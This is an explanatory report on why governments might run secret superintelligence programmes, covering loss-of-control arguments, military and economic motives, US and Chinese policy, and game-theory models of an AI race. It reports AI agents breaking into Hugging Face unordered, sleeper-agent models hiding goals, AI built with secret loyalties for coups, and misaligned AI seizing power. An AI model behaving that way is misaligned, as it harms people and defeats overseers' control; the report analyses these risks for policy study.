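# Secret State Superintelligence Programmes: Why Governments Might Pursue Them and How They Might Be Deterred

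## What would count as a secret superintelligence programme?

A state has a secret superintelligence programme if it runs or backs an effort to build superintelligence and hides that effort from other states. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to military planning. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built one yet, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that experts have not agreed on a technical threshold for superintelligence. Many researchers warn that such a system could escape its makers' control and kill everyone. A government might want one anyway, for military or economic power or because it fears that a rival will build one first, and it might prefer to build it in secret.

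### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Many strategic studies in this field are about AGI, so their conclusions do not always apply to superintelligence. People also disagree about what "AGI" means. Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), explains that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid the term for this reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book arguing that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Superintelligence may still follow soon after AGI, because an AGI could help to design and train a more capable successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

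In the United States, the word "superintelligence" now has a second, official meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order's text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, ties the new term to the technologies that existing law calls AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. A US government document about a "Super Intelligence" project may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot.

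Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips, and often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. To train a model, engineers set up billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then run algorithms that adjust them over months while processing trillions of words. The finished numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Weights are data, so a secret programme could steal a copy and have the model without repeating the training.

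### Why many researchers expect loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. They represent one committed school of thought, but some people outside it share their concern. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind current AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20% (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former UK Defence Secretary argues that states should prohibit superintelligent AI.

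The argument starts from how developers make AI. They train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell how the model will behave. Training also tends to produce systems that act as if they had goals. A chess engine defends its queen because that helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it fair to say that the engine wants to win, without claiming that it has feelings. Companies try to make AI more goal-directed because an agent that pursues an aim on its own is useful. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists that economic value among the reasons to expect goal-directed systems, though she goes on to criticise the wider argument.

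A system's goals may not be the ones its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but humans ended up craving ice cream. Likewise, a system that is helpful in tests after training could turn out to have other goals in new conditions. If it were also far more capable than its makers, it could think faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and use technologies they had not thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers might get no second attempt, because a superintelligence's first serious failure could remove their power to correct it.

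Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, rejects the premise, saying that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control AI. Persuasion's *the misguided panic about superintelligence* argues that advanced AI is more likely to reduce threats to humanity than to add to them, since a system that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine. Kraus accepts more of the argument but considers it unproven. He points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, run tests and change course. Intelligence is also not the same as power. Cheap AI monitors could watch a capable system for signs of plotting, laboratories could tighten their security, and even a very clever machine might need slow physical experiments before it could build new weapons.

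Much then depends on whether progress comes in a jump. If each generation of AI is only somewhat stronger than the last, developers can use the present one to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods which work on systems too weak to kill anyone may fail on the first system strong enough to do so. Kraus answers that they never show why the change should be so sharp. Neither side has an experiment that settles this, and all the probabilities people assign to the outcome are judgements.

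One of the doubters' points is now weaker. Kraus wrote in December 2025 that superintelligence would develop mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants, but in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents acted autonomously, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The incident falls far short of a machine overpowering its makers, but it does show present systems doing serious harm that nobody ordered.

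Participants in this dispute seldom discuss how secrecy affects it. Several of Kraus's reasons for hope depend on openness, because they rely on companies having to obey laws such as Europe's AI Act, the public becoming alarmed, and governments responding. Engineers in a secret programme could still stop and test, but most of the outside pressure to do so would be gone. On the other hand, Barnett and Scher count central control over safeguards and less spread of dangerous models as real advantages of a government-run project, though they still rate its risk of loss of control as high.

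### The state of AI in late 2026

The most striking recent result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026, having developed it with an internal version of Claude, the company's AI model. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human could check it by hand. The organisation behind Lean confirmed the proof within a day.

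A machine that outpaces a professional mathematician is not yet superintelligence, and general-purpose systems still make basic errors in long projects. The case is still relevant to secrecy. Alpöge used an internal version of the model, and outsiders learned what it could do because the company chose to publish.

AI also does a growing part of AI research. Anthropic says that it is giving AI agents more and more of its development work, although no company has shown a system that develops its successor with no human involved, according to Outlook India. Still, expectations have moved quickly. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligence could arrive in 2027. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same month that it "is arriving", and he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of self-improvement without constraints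 (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). Wang sells the technology he is warning about, so his claim about timing deserves some caution.

Private companies, not governments, are doing this work in public view. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* that investors put $23 billion into 29 new research laboratories, separate from the large firms, over two years. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, names superintelligence as its only product. The US government's open effort to apply AI to science, the Genesis Mission, has over $5 billion in announced federal money, according to a White House statement reported in 1news.az's *Белый дом*. Townhall reports that developers have promised it a further $2.4 billion in compute. These sums measure different things and leave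 out any secret government spending, but they suggest where a government would have to look for chips, people and models.

### Three forms of secret programme

To count as a secret superintelligence programme, a project must aim at superintelligence, and a state must be hiding its own part in it. A classified military tool that uses an existing model to sort satellite images does not count, because it is not aimed at superintelligence. A government that openly funds a company, buys its products or tests its models does not meet the definition either, because it is not hiding its role.

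Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the hardware it would need can't be estimated reliably. Today's leading models offer a rough starting point. Barnett and Scher say that training one takes many thousands of advanced chips. Nvidia rates the larger version of the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw 7 megawatts and 100,000 can draw 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. The compute needed could fall with better methods or rise if the race goes on longer.

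The simplest case is a classified state laboratory, in which the government owns the machines and employs the staff, much as it would for a weapon. The laboratory needs large numbers of chips, a site with enough electricity, a model to start from, and researchers, most of whom now work for companies and would leave noticeable gaps there. A government with leading AI companies in its territory could buy or commandeer a model. Other governments might steal the weights, but they would lack the skill that produced the model and would still need chips and researchers to improve it. The closest example in the literature is the "US National Project" that Barnett and Scher analyse, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. Their version need not be secret, and they leave open how the government would incorporate existing company projects.

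A company's project under hidden state direction needs far fewer new resources, because the company already has the data centre, power supply, staff and models, and an ordinary reason to have them. The state has to hide who asked for the work, what it is for and who will control the result. Large developers already use much of their compute internally. Townhall cites an unattributed estimate that they spend less than 40% of their compute on running models for users, and an outsider who can see the building cannot easily tell what the rest is used for. A laboratory that released little would not stand out either, since fewer than 35% of the new laboratories in *The Economist*'s count had released a commercial product and only slightly more than half had published code. The weak point is people, since executives and engineers would know, and any outside evaluators the company has let in might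 too.

Another form is a hidden project inside a country that has signed a ban. No international ban on superintelligence exists, so this form is hypothetical for now. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which states would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence, and Barnett and Scher want states to build the means for an international halt. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that would be domestic law. A state that cheated on a treaty would need chips that inspectors had missed, electricity that it could plausibly attribute to another use, and researchers with a cover story. Its main advantage would be that it still had weights, algorithms and trained people from before the ban. It might also manage with fewer chips than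 a laboratory in an open race, since its rivals would have stopped and it could work more slowly. Opponents of a ban, whose views Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* describes, expect that research would go underground or to less trustworthy states, though this prediction has not been tested.

### Ways of discouraging one

Other states would have reason to care about any of these projects, especially if they thought the builder could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every other state, including its nuclear forces. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first builder would gain this kind of advantage. A state that shares this belief may consider a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival before it becomes stronger.

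Deterrence is the attempt to make the rival decide against the project. Deterrence by denial makes the project unlikely to succeed. For example, if inspectors would probably find the data centre before it produced anything, building it looks like a waste of money. Deterrence by punishment leaves the project possible but threatens a penalty afterwards, such as sanctions or military retaliation. A threat of sabotage can be either. Threatening to wreck the training run is denial, because the builder would not get the result, while threatening to hit the builder's power grid in revenge is punishment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

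Threats work badly if the state that gives in expects to suffer anyway. It needs assurance, a credible promise that others will not attack or exploit it if it holds back. Any bargain also needs verification, a process that gives each side justified confidence that the other is complying.

### Public evidence of existing programmes

There appear to have been no confirmed news reports since October 2026 of a government running a secret superintelligence programme. The press has documented open activity in the United States. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the Pentagon's research chief among its members. Its announced mandate is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead, and does not mention building a model. It has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, according to *The Wall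 Street Journal* as cited in 24 Chasa's *Белият дом дава 120 дни на специалисти да докладват за рисковете*. Having an intelligence chief in charge invites suspicion, and mistranslation has added to the problem. MK.ru's *Трамп объявил о создании «Сил сверхразведки»* (2026) translates "intelligence" with the Russian word for espionage, which makes the group sound like a super-spying force.

Antipov (2026) alleges in *Секретные тесты АНБ, закрытый доступ и 30 дней в тени*, an article for a Russian security news site, that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, has conducted secret tests. He also says that the White House is quietly taking control of the development of advanced AI. If he is right, that would be a step towards a company project under hidden state direction, but it would not be enough to count as one, because a government can test and restrict a model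 without ordering anyone to build superintelligence.

The lack of confirmed reports is weak evidence that no programme exists. A company project secretly directed by a government could look like normal business from the outside, and reporters have far less access to laboratories in China or Russia than to those in California.

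## Why would a government treat superintelligence as an asset?

Superintelligence could give a state better weapons, faster economic growth and better intelligence gathering. Even a government that wants none of these may fear that a rival will get them first. A leader could also use the technology to stay in power, and agencies and companies could profit from a large programme, so they have their own reasons to want one.

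*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes five ways AGI could change the power of the United States and China. AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give a state influence over what people around the world read and believe, and produce new military capabilities. Large-scale misalignment (AI with goals its makers did not intend) or loss of control could do great damage. Finally, all these changes could have political effects, for example if mass unemployment brought down a government. CNAS considers how a state could lose power as well as gain it, and does not expect AGI to automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

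### Military superiority and nuclear deterrence

The most ambitious claim is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, enough for "complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* quotes that phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it in 2014.

The usual explanation of how superintelligence would give a state an advantage is that it would speed up research. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of finding submarines. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, the next ten years would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The US Navy plans to have twelve Columbia-class submarines carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, the science of detection would be fifty years beyond the level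 that planners expected at the end of that submarine's service.

A way to find missile submarines would matter because nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back. The submarines provide that ability because an enemy can't find them, and an enemy who could might sink them first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* discusses other "wonder-weapons" that forecasters have imagined, including a cyberattack that completely disarms an opponent and a way to locate all its nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 manifesto *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines impenetrable missile defences and robot factories producing millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks a decisive military advantage would not require "godlike" technology.

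An attack of this kind would have to work almost perfectly. If it destroyed nine submarines out of ten, the tenth could still destroy several cities. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real target. Perry World House also points out that better weapons do not remove the limits on turning military strength into political results. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban and still lost the war in Afghanistan. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains opposing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. Still, a government with nuclear weapons would take seriously even a small chance of losing its deterrent, so the claim could motivate a programme even if it is not well supported.

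### Economic growth

AI that can do most human work would let a country add workers by making chips and robots instead of waiting for children to grow up. Some of these AI workers could do research, which would make later ones cheaper. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible, compared with the usual two or three percent in rich countries.

Whether this would bring dominance depends on whether growth keeps accelerating. If two countries both grow at a constant 3% a year and one is a year ahead, the leader stays 3% larger. At a constant 30%, it stays 30% larger. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* considers what happens if the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose an economy takes eight years to double, then four, two and one, then six months and three months, while a rival follows the same path one year later. The leader is twice the rival's size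 after four doublings and about five times its size after six, without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm.

No economy has ever grown like this, and shortages of energy or minerals could stop it early. The calculation also assumes that other countries neither intervene nor learn faster from the leader's example. RAND researchers describe two views of early leads in AGI. In one, rivals imitate and invest until the lead disappears, and only how fast this happens is uncertain. In the other, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader make its advantage permanent.

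Economic growth is a better reason for a government to want advanced AI than to want a *secret* programme. To raise output across an economy, millions of people and firms have to use the technology, and such widespread use is hard to hide.

### Intelligence and cyber power

Spy agencies lack the staff to read everything they collect, and skilled hackers are scarce. AI could ease both shortages. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million graphics processors devoted to AI, and that in one day these could together write several times as much text as all the books in history. They add that nobody has yet found a way to turn output on that scale into a basic change in national power.

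A government could benefit sooner from using superintelligence in cyber operations. A model that can find flaws in software can run as thousands of copies, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that groups of agents can already break into a real company. Jay Clayton, the US intelligence director, said in an interview that superintelligence "amplifies" existing cyber threats to water, electricity, defence and communications, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. An official who believes this has reason to protect his own country's networks and to want the ability to attack those of other countries.

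A state with a large lead in cyber power might also be able to use it to stay ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes a leader using its advantage to interfere with its rivals' AI development, then building up economic and eventually military dominance. However, an intelligence agency would get much of the value earlier, from systems well short of superintelligence.

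### Fear of a rival's lead

A government might build superintelligence even if it considers this a terrible idea, because it expects someone else to build it. Harris and Harris (2025) set out this case in detail in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They work at Gladstone AI, an American company that studies the national security risks of AI. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators, about how a government-backed project might work. They think the right kind of project could give the United States a "decisive – possibly permanent" advantage.

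Their proposed project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start. They think the country may have to begin work within months on a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The project would also need a counterintelligence operation to disrupt similar projects abroad. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories or contract with them, and they recommend some security measures even if no national project goes ahead.

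Harris and Harris worry most about theft, and believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Because US agencies do not spy on American companies, Harris and Harris think Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does. They fear that an American laboratory will get close to superintelligence, China will copy what it needs and quietly sabotage the laboratory, and Chinese companies will finish the work. Many of their interviewees are anonymous and parts of the published text are redacted, so outsiders can't check how far Chinese intelligence has penetrated the laboratories.

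The report says that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and it ranks an uncontrolled American system alongside a Chinese victory as an outcome to avoid. A rushed project to prevent a Chinese victory could produce an uncontrolled American system. The report acknowledges this problem but does not solve it. It calls for the project to test its methods of control as it goes, but it also calls for speed.

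Even a small gap can cause this fear because, as IAPS explains, a slight lead could widen quickly once one side automates AI research. Anthropic argues in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies should build the most capable systems first because authoritarian governments could use them for repression and military advantage. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States. A Chinese planner who reads Harris and Harris will find Americans proposing to disrupt Chinese projects, and so has good reason to start one early and protect it well.

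### Power at home

Even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out policy and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence on others, and that a very small group, perhaps one person, could then seize a state, including an established democracy.

A leader could seize power by replacing people with loyal AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but under pressure to deploy quickly, nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots would obey some illegal orders.

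The loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI project could tell obedient systems to build a successor that secretly serves him, and that successor could pass the same loyalty on to later systems until one of them runs military equipment. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In a third route, a few officials could keep the best system for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the forces that might stop them. This route doesn't require the army to use AI at the start. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units out of the fight.

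A secret state programme would make all of this easier, since few people would know what the system could do and outside auditors could not inspect it. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Harris and Harris are much keener on a national project, but they also want something like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person can use superintelligence unchecked.

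These scenarios depend on AI well beyond today's systems, and some also require militaries to use it widely. They also assume that the system really obeys the plotter. Forethought says that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a time, until the AI took power itself. Seizing power is a possible motive for starting a superintelligence programme, but there is no public evidence that any leader has started one for that reason.

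### Agencies and contractors

A national programme would bring budgets and staff to the agency that ran it, and contracts to its suppliers. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a US company asked for government support. Participants often favoured capital investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures might be sensible, but each would also benefit an AI company.

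Governments also depend on the companies for advice. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the leading laboratories hold most of the knowledge about what the models can and can't do, which makes them partners that states need and powerful actors in their own right. An official who wants to know whether a rival is about to pull ahead may have to ask people whose income depends on the answer. Their advice could still be right. Anthropic, for example, may sincerely believe that democracies should lead, but it also gains if its own government agrees.

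### What the United States has said and done

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes this recommendation and notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" three months later. Wright's department runs national laboratories that began as part of the original Manhattan Project. The commission can only advise Congress, which has not openly set up such a programme.

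*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes the White House's July 2025 action plan, "Winning the AI Race", as promising overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country achieves dominance. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. However, its projects use AI in combat, intelligence and administration, and do not include building superintelligence.

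By autumn the administration was paying more attention to risk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

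The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced days later, also seems meant more to supervise AI development than to build AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, which a weapons programme would be unlikely to do. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it is considering whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat", though he also said he did not want to hold developers back.

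Trump has been clearer about speed, saying in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News) and later that regulation should not stifle AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation (Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). Clayton names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and says "We need to stay ahead of them". Together, these statements describe a government that wants private companies to keep the lead and is willing to supervise them lightly.

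A rival's intelligence service could read more into the Force than its known duties support. A commentator in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale makes this mistake, comparing the Force to the Manhattan Project and interpreting Clayton's appointment as turning superintelligence into a strategic mission outside ordinary politics.

### What China has said and done

China's public documents mostly concern the use of AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and included military applications. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government, but sets no date for AGI or superintelligence.

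Chinese industry fits this pattern fairly well. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says the United States leads in large models and the software around them, while China leads in physical AI, such as robots. Chinese policymakers are also trying to build a fully self-reliant chip supply and to get more from less computing power. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says Chinese firms generally accept "good enough" models and compete on price and speed, and cites 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) says AI is a strategic priority for both governments but their strategies differ dramatically.

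Some evidence supports the opposite view. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly described a path to artificial superintelligence in September 2025, and DeepSeek has long said that its aim is AGI. Harris and Harris suggest that Chinese infrastructure investments, worth about $250 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, could be the first step in a national superintelligence strategy. But data centres also serve ordinary customers, so the spending fits an adoption policy equally well.

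The public evidence fits a policy of wide AI adoption better than a race to superintelligence. It can't rule out that Beijing is also secretly pursuing superintelligence, and a state that builds factories, power stations and its own chips for ordinary AI would already have much of what it needed if it later decided to race. The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether China races will depend partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it would be to catch up. American predictions of a race with a single winner could therefore help to cause one.

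### Is there a finish line?

Critics of the AI race say that no single advance would win it. The Cipher Brief article argues that AI is a continuous technology with no threshold that confers a decisive advantage. It estimates that the American lead over China has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, despite strict export controls. *The Myth of the AI Race* adds that the two countries are taking different paths to leadership. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces much of the zero-sum thinking in Washington to the belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins.

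Armed forces also have to adopt what engineers invent. In an interview with Pruet and colleagues, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a force that can't do this to a person who sits down to a feast but cannot open his mouth. The Cipher Brief article says that the US military can take more than a year to certify a model and its supplier. A country with a slightly worse model could gain a military advantage if its armed forces adopted it faster.

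This is strong evidence about current AI, but how far it applies to superintelligence depends on what happens if AI automates AI research. If a laboratory began to make a year's progress every month, a three-month lead would equal three years of progress at the old rate, and a rival might not have time to copy it. The lead would be worth much less if physical experiments, chip production or military adoption were still slow. Nobody has yet run a fully automated research programme, so both sides are extrapolating.

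Secrecy could also help a country keep its lead. AI has spread quickly partly because companies publish research, sell access to their models and sometimes release the weights. A secret programme would do none of this, so its rivals would have to steal the work or repeat it. If Harris and Harris are right about how easily China can steal from American laboratories, the first country could still lose its lead, and a project would have to fix its security before it could count on any advantage.

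Gibbons objects to the nuclear analogy itself. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, while company executives decide when to release AI models. Most of the harm she discusses would come after release, from people who misuse the models. Nothing involving nuclear weapons resembles giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person.

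Her criticism applies best to the commercial industry. A hidden state project with one customer and no public release would look much more like the Manhattan Project. The remaining difference is that the wartime scientists could test their device in the desert, whereas people building a superintelligence might not know when they had succeeded, or whether the system would obey them.

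## Can it be rational to race towards something that might kill everyone?

Racing can be rational for a leader who believes a rival will probably build superintelligence anyway. Rational here means choosing the option with the best expected result by the leader's own values, which may be selfish or badly informed. Such a leader can fear extinction as much as critics of the race do and still start a programme, because staying out would not remove the danger.

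Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this reasoning. Researchers have built several models of the race since 2024, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about what a state gains or avoids by holding back.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they stay silent than if they betray each other. An AI race has this structure if each state prefers to build superintelligence whether or not its rival does, but both would be worse off if both built it than if neither did. A promise to hold back is then worth little, since each side would gain by breaking it.

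In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer a share of the stag to a hare. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry, so each needs to be confident that the other will hunt the stag. Hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can gain by changing plans alone.

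The race is a prisoner's dilemma if a state would want to build even if it knew for certain that its rival would not, and a stag hunt if it would then rather hold back. In either game, a state that is certain its rival is building will want to build too, so a stag hunt makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Two models from RAND

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both countries'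 payoffs fall by c, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and war.

If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, for an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the expected loss from catastrophe, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if coming first is worth 80 more than coming second and x is 0.25, the gain is 20, so restraint is the better choice only if the expected loss from catastrophe is above 20. If the rival accelerates, both countries face c anyway, and a country that stays slow only lowers its own chance of coming first.

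In another version, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Leaders who think AGI is about to arrive have less to lose by breaking an understanding.

When applied to superintelligence, the model's weakest assumptions are that developing at the baseline pace carries no risk of catastrophe and that AGI arrives whatever the countries do. They can develop it quickly or slowly, but they cannot choose to leave it unbuilt. If superintelligence would escape control even after careful work, slow development is dangerous too. The model also assumes that both governments see the risks the same way, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Finally, not everyone accepts its assumption that speed adds danger. In a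 collection of papers on the AGI race that Perry World House and RAND jointly commissioned, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating development could enhance strategic stability.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Prospects improve only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, which could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

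This hopeful result depends on both governments taking those accumulating risks seriously. A government that doubts them faces the same incentives as in the earlier versions of the game. The two RAND models also differ on repetition, which can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but increases instability in Root's. Game theory alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether the two countries would learn to cooperate over a long rivalry.

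### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act above all to survive. They argue that these premises, if true, make racing self-defeating.

One reason is war, because a country that expects to be permanently at America's mercy has a motive to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a rival might lack this motive. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but they think this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. Or the rival might believe it could still win, which requires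 a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Good security does not solve the problem either, because keeping China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead would make an attack more tempting.

A country that races also risks losing control of the system it builds. Gradual progress would let other countries keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in what AI can do. Engineers would have the least time to adapt their methods of control during such a leap, and a system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. Even a system that obeyed would give a few people overwhelming power at home, and could end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

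Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is at least 89% likely to build. This is why they believe even imperfect verification could be enough.

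The weak point is the payoff of 2 for a solo project. A leader who values a successful solo project more than mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a leader who trusts the country's engineers to prevent it can accept much of their argument and still prefer to win. Concentrated power is also a drawback only to a leader who objects to it, and a ruler who wants to stay in office for life may see it as a benefit.

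They also describe a case in which a rational state builds. The United States believes its own project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. This conclusion depends heavily on treating conquest and extinction as equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton considered extinction worse when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporise the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

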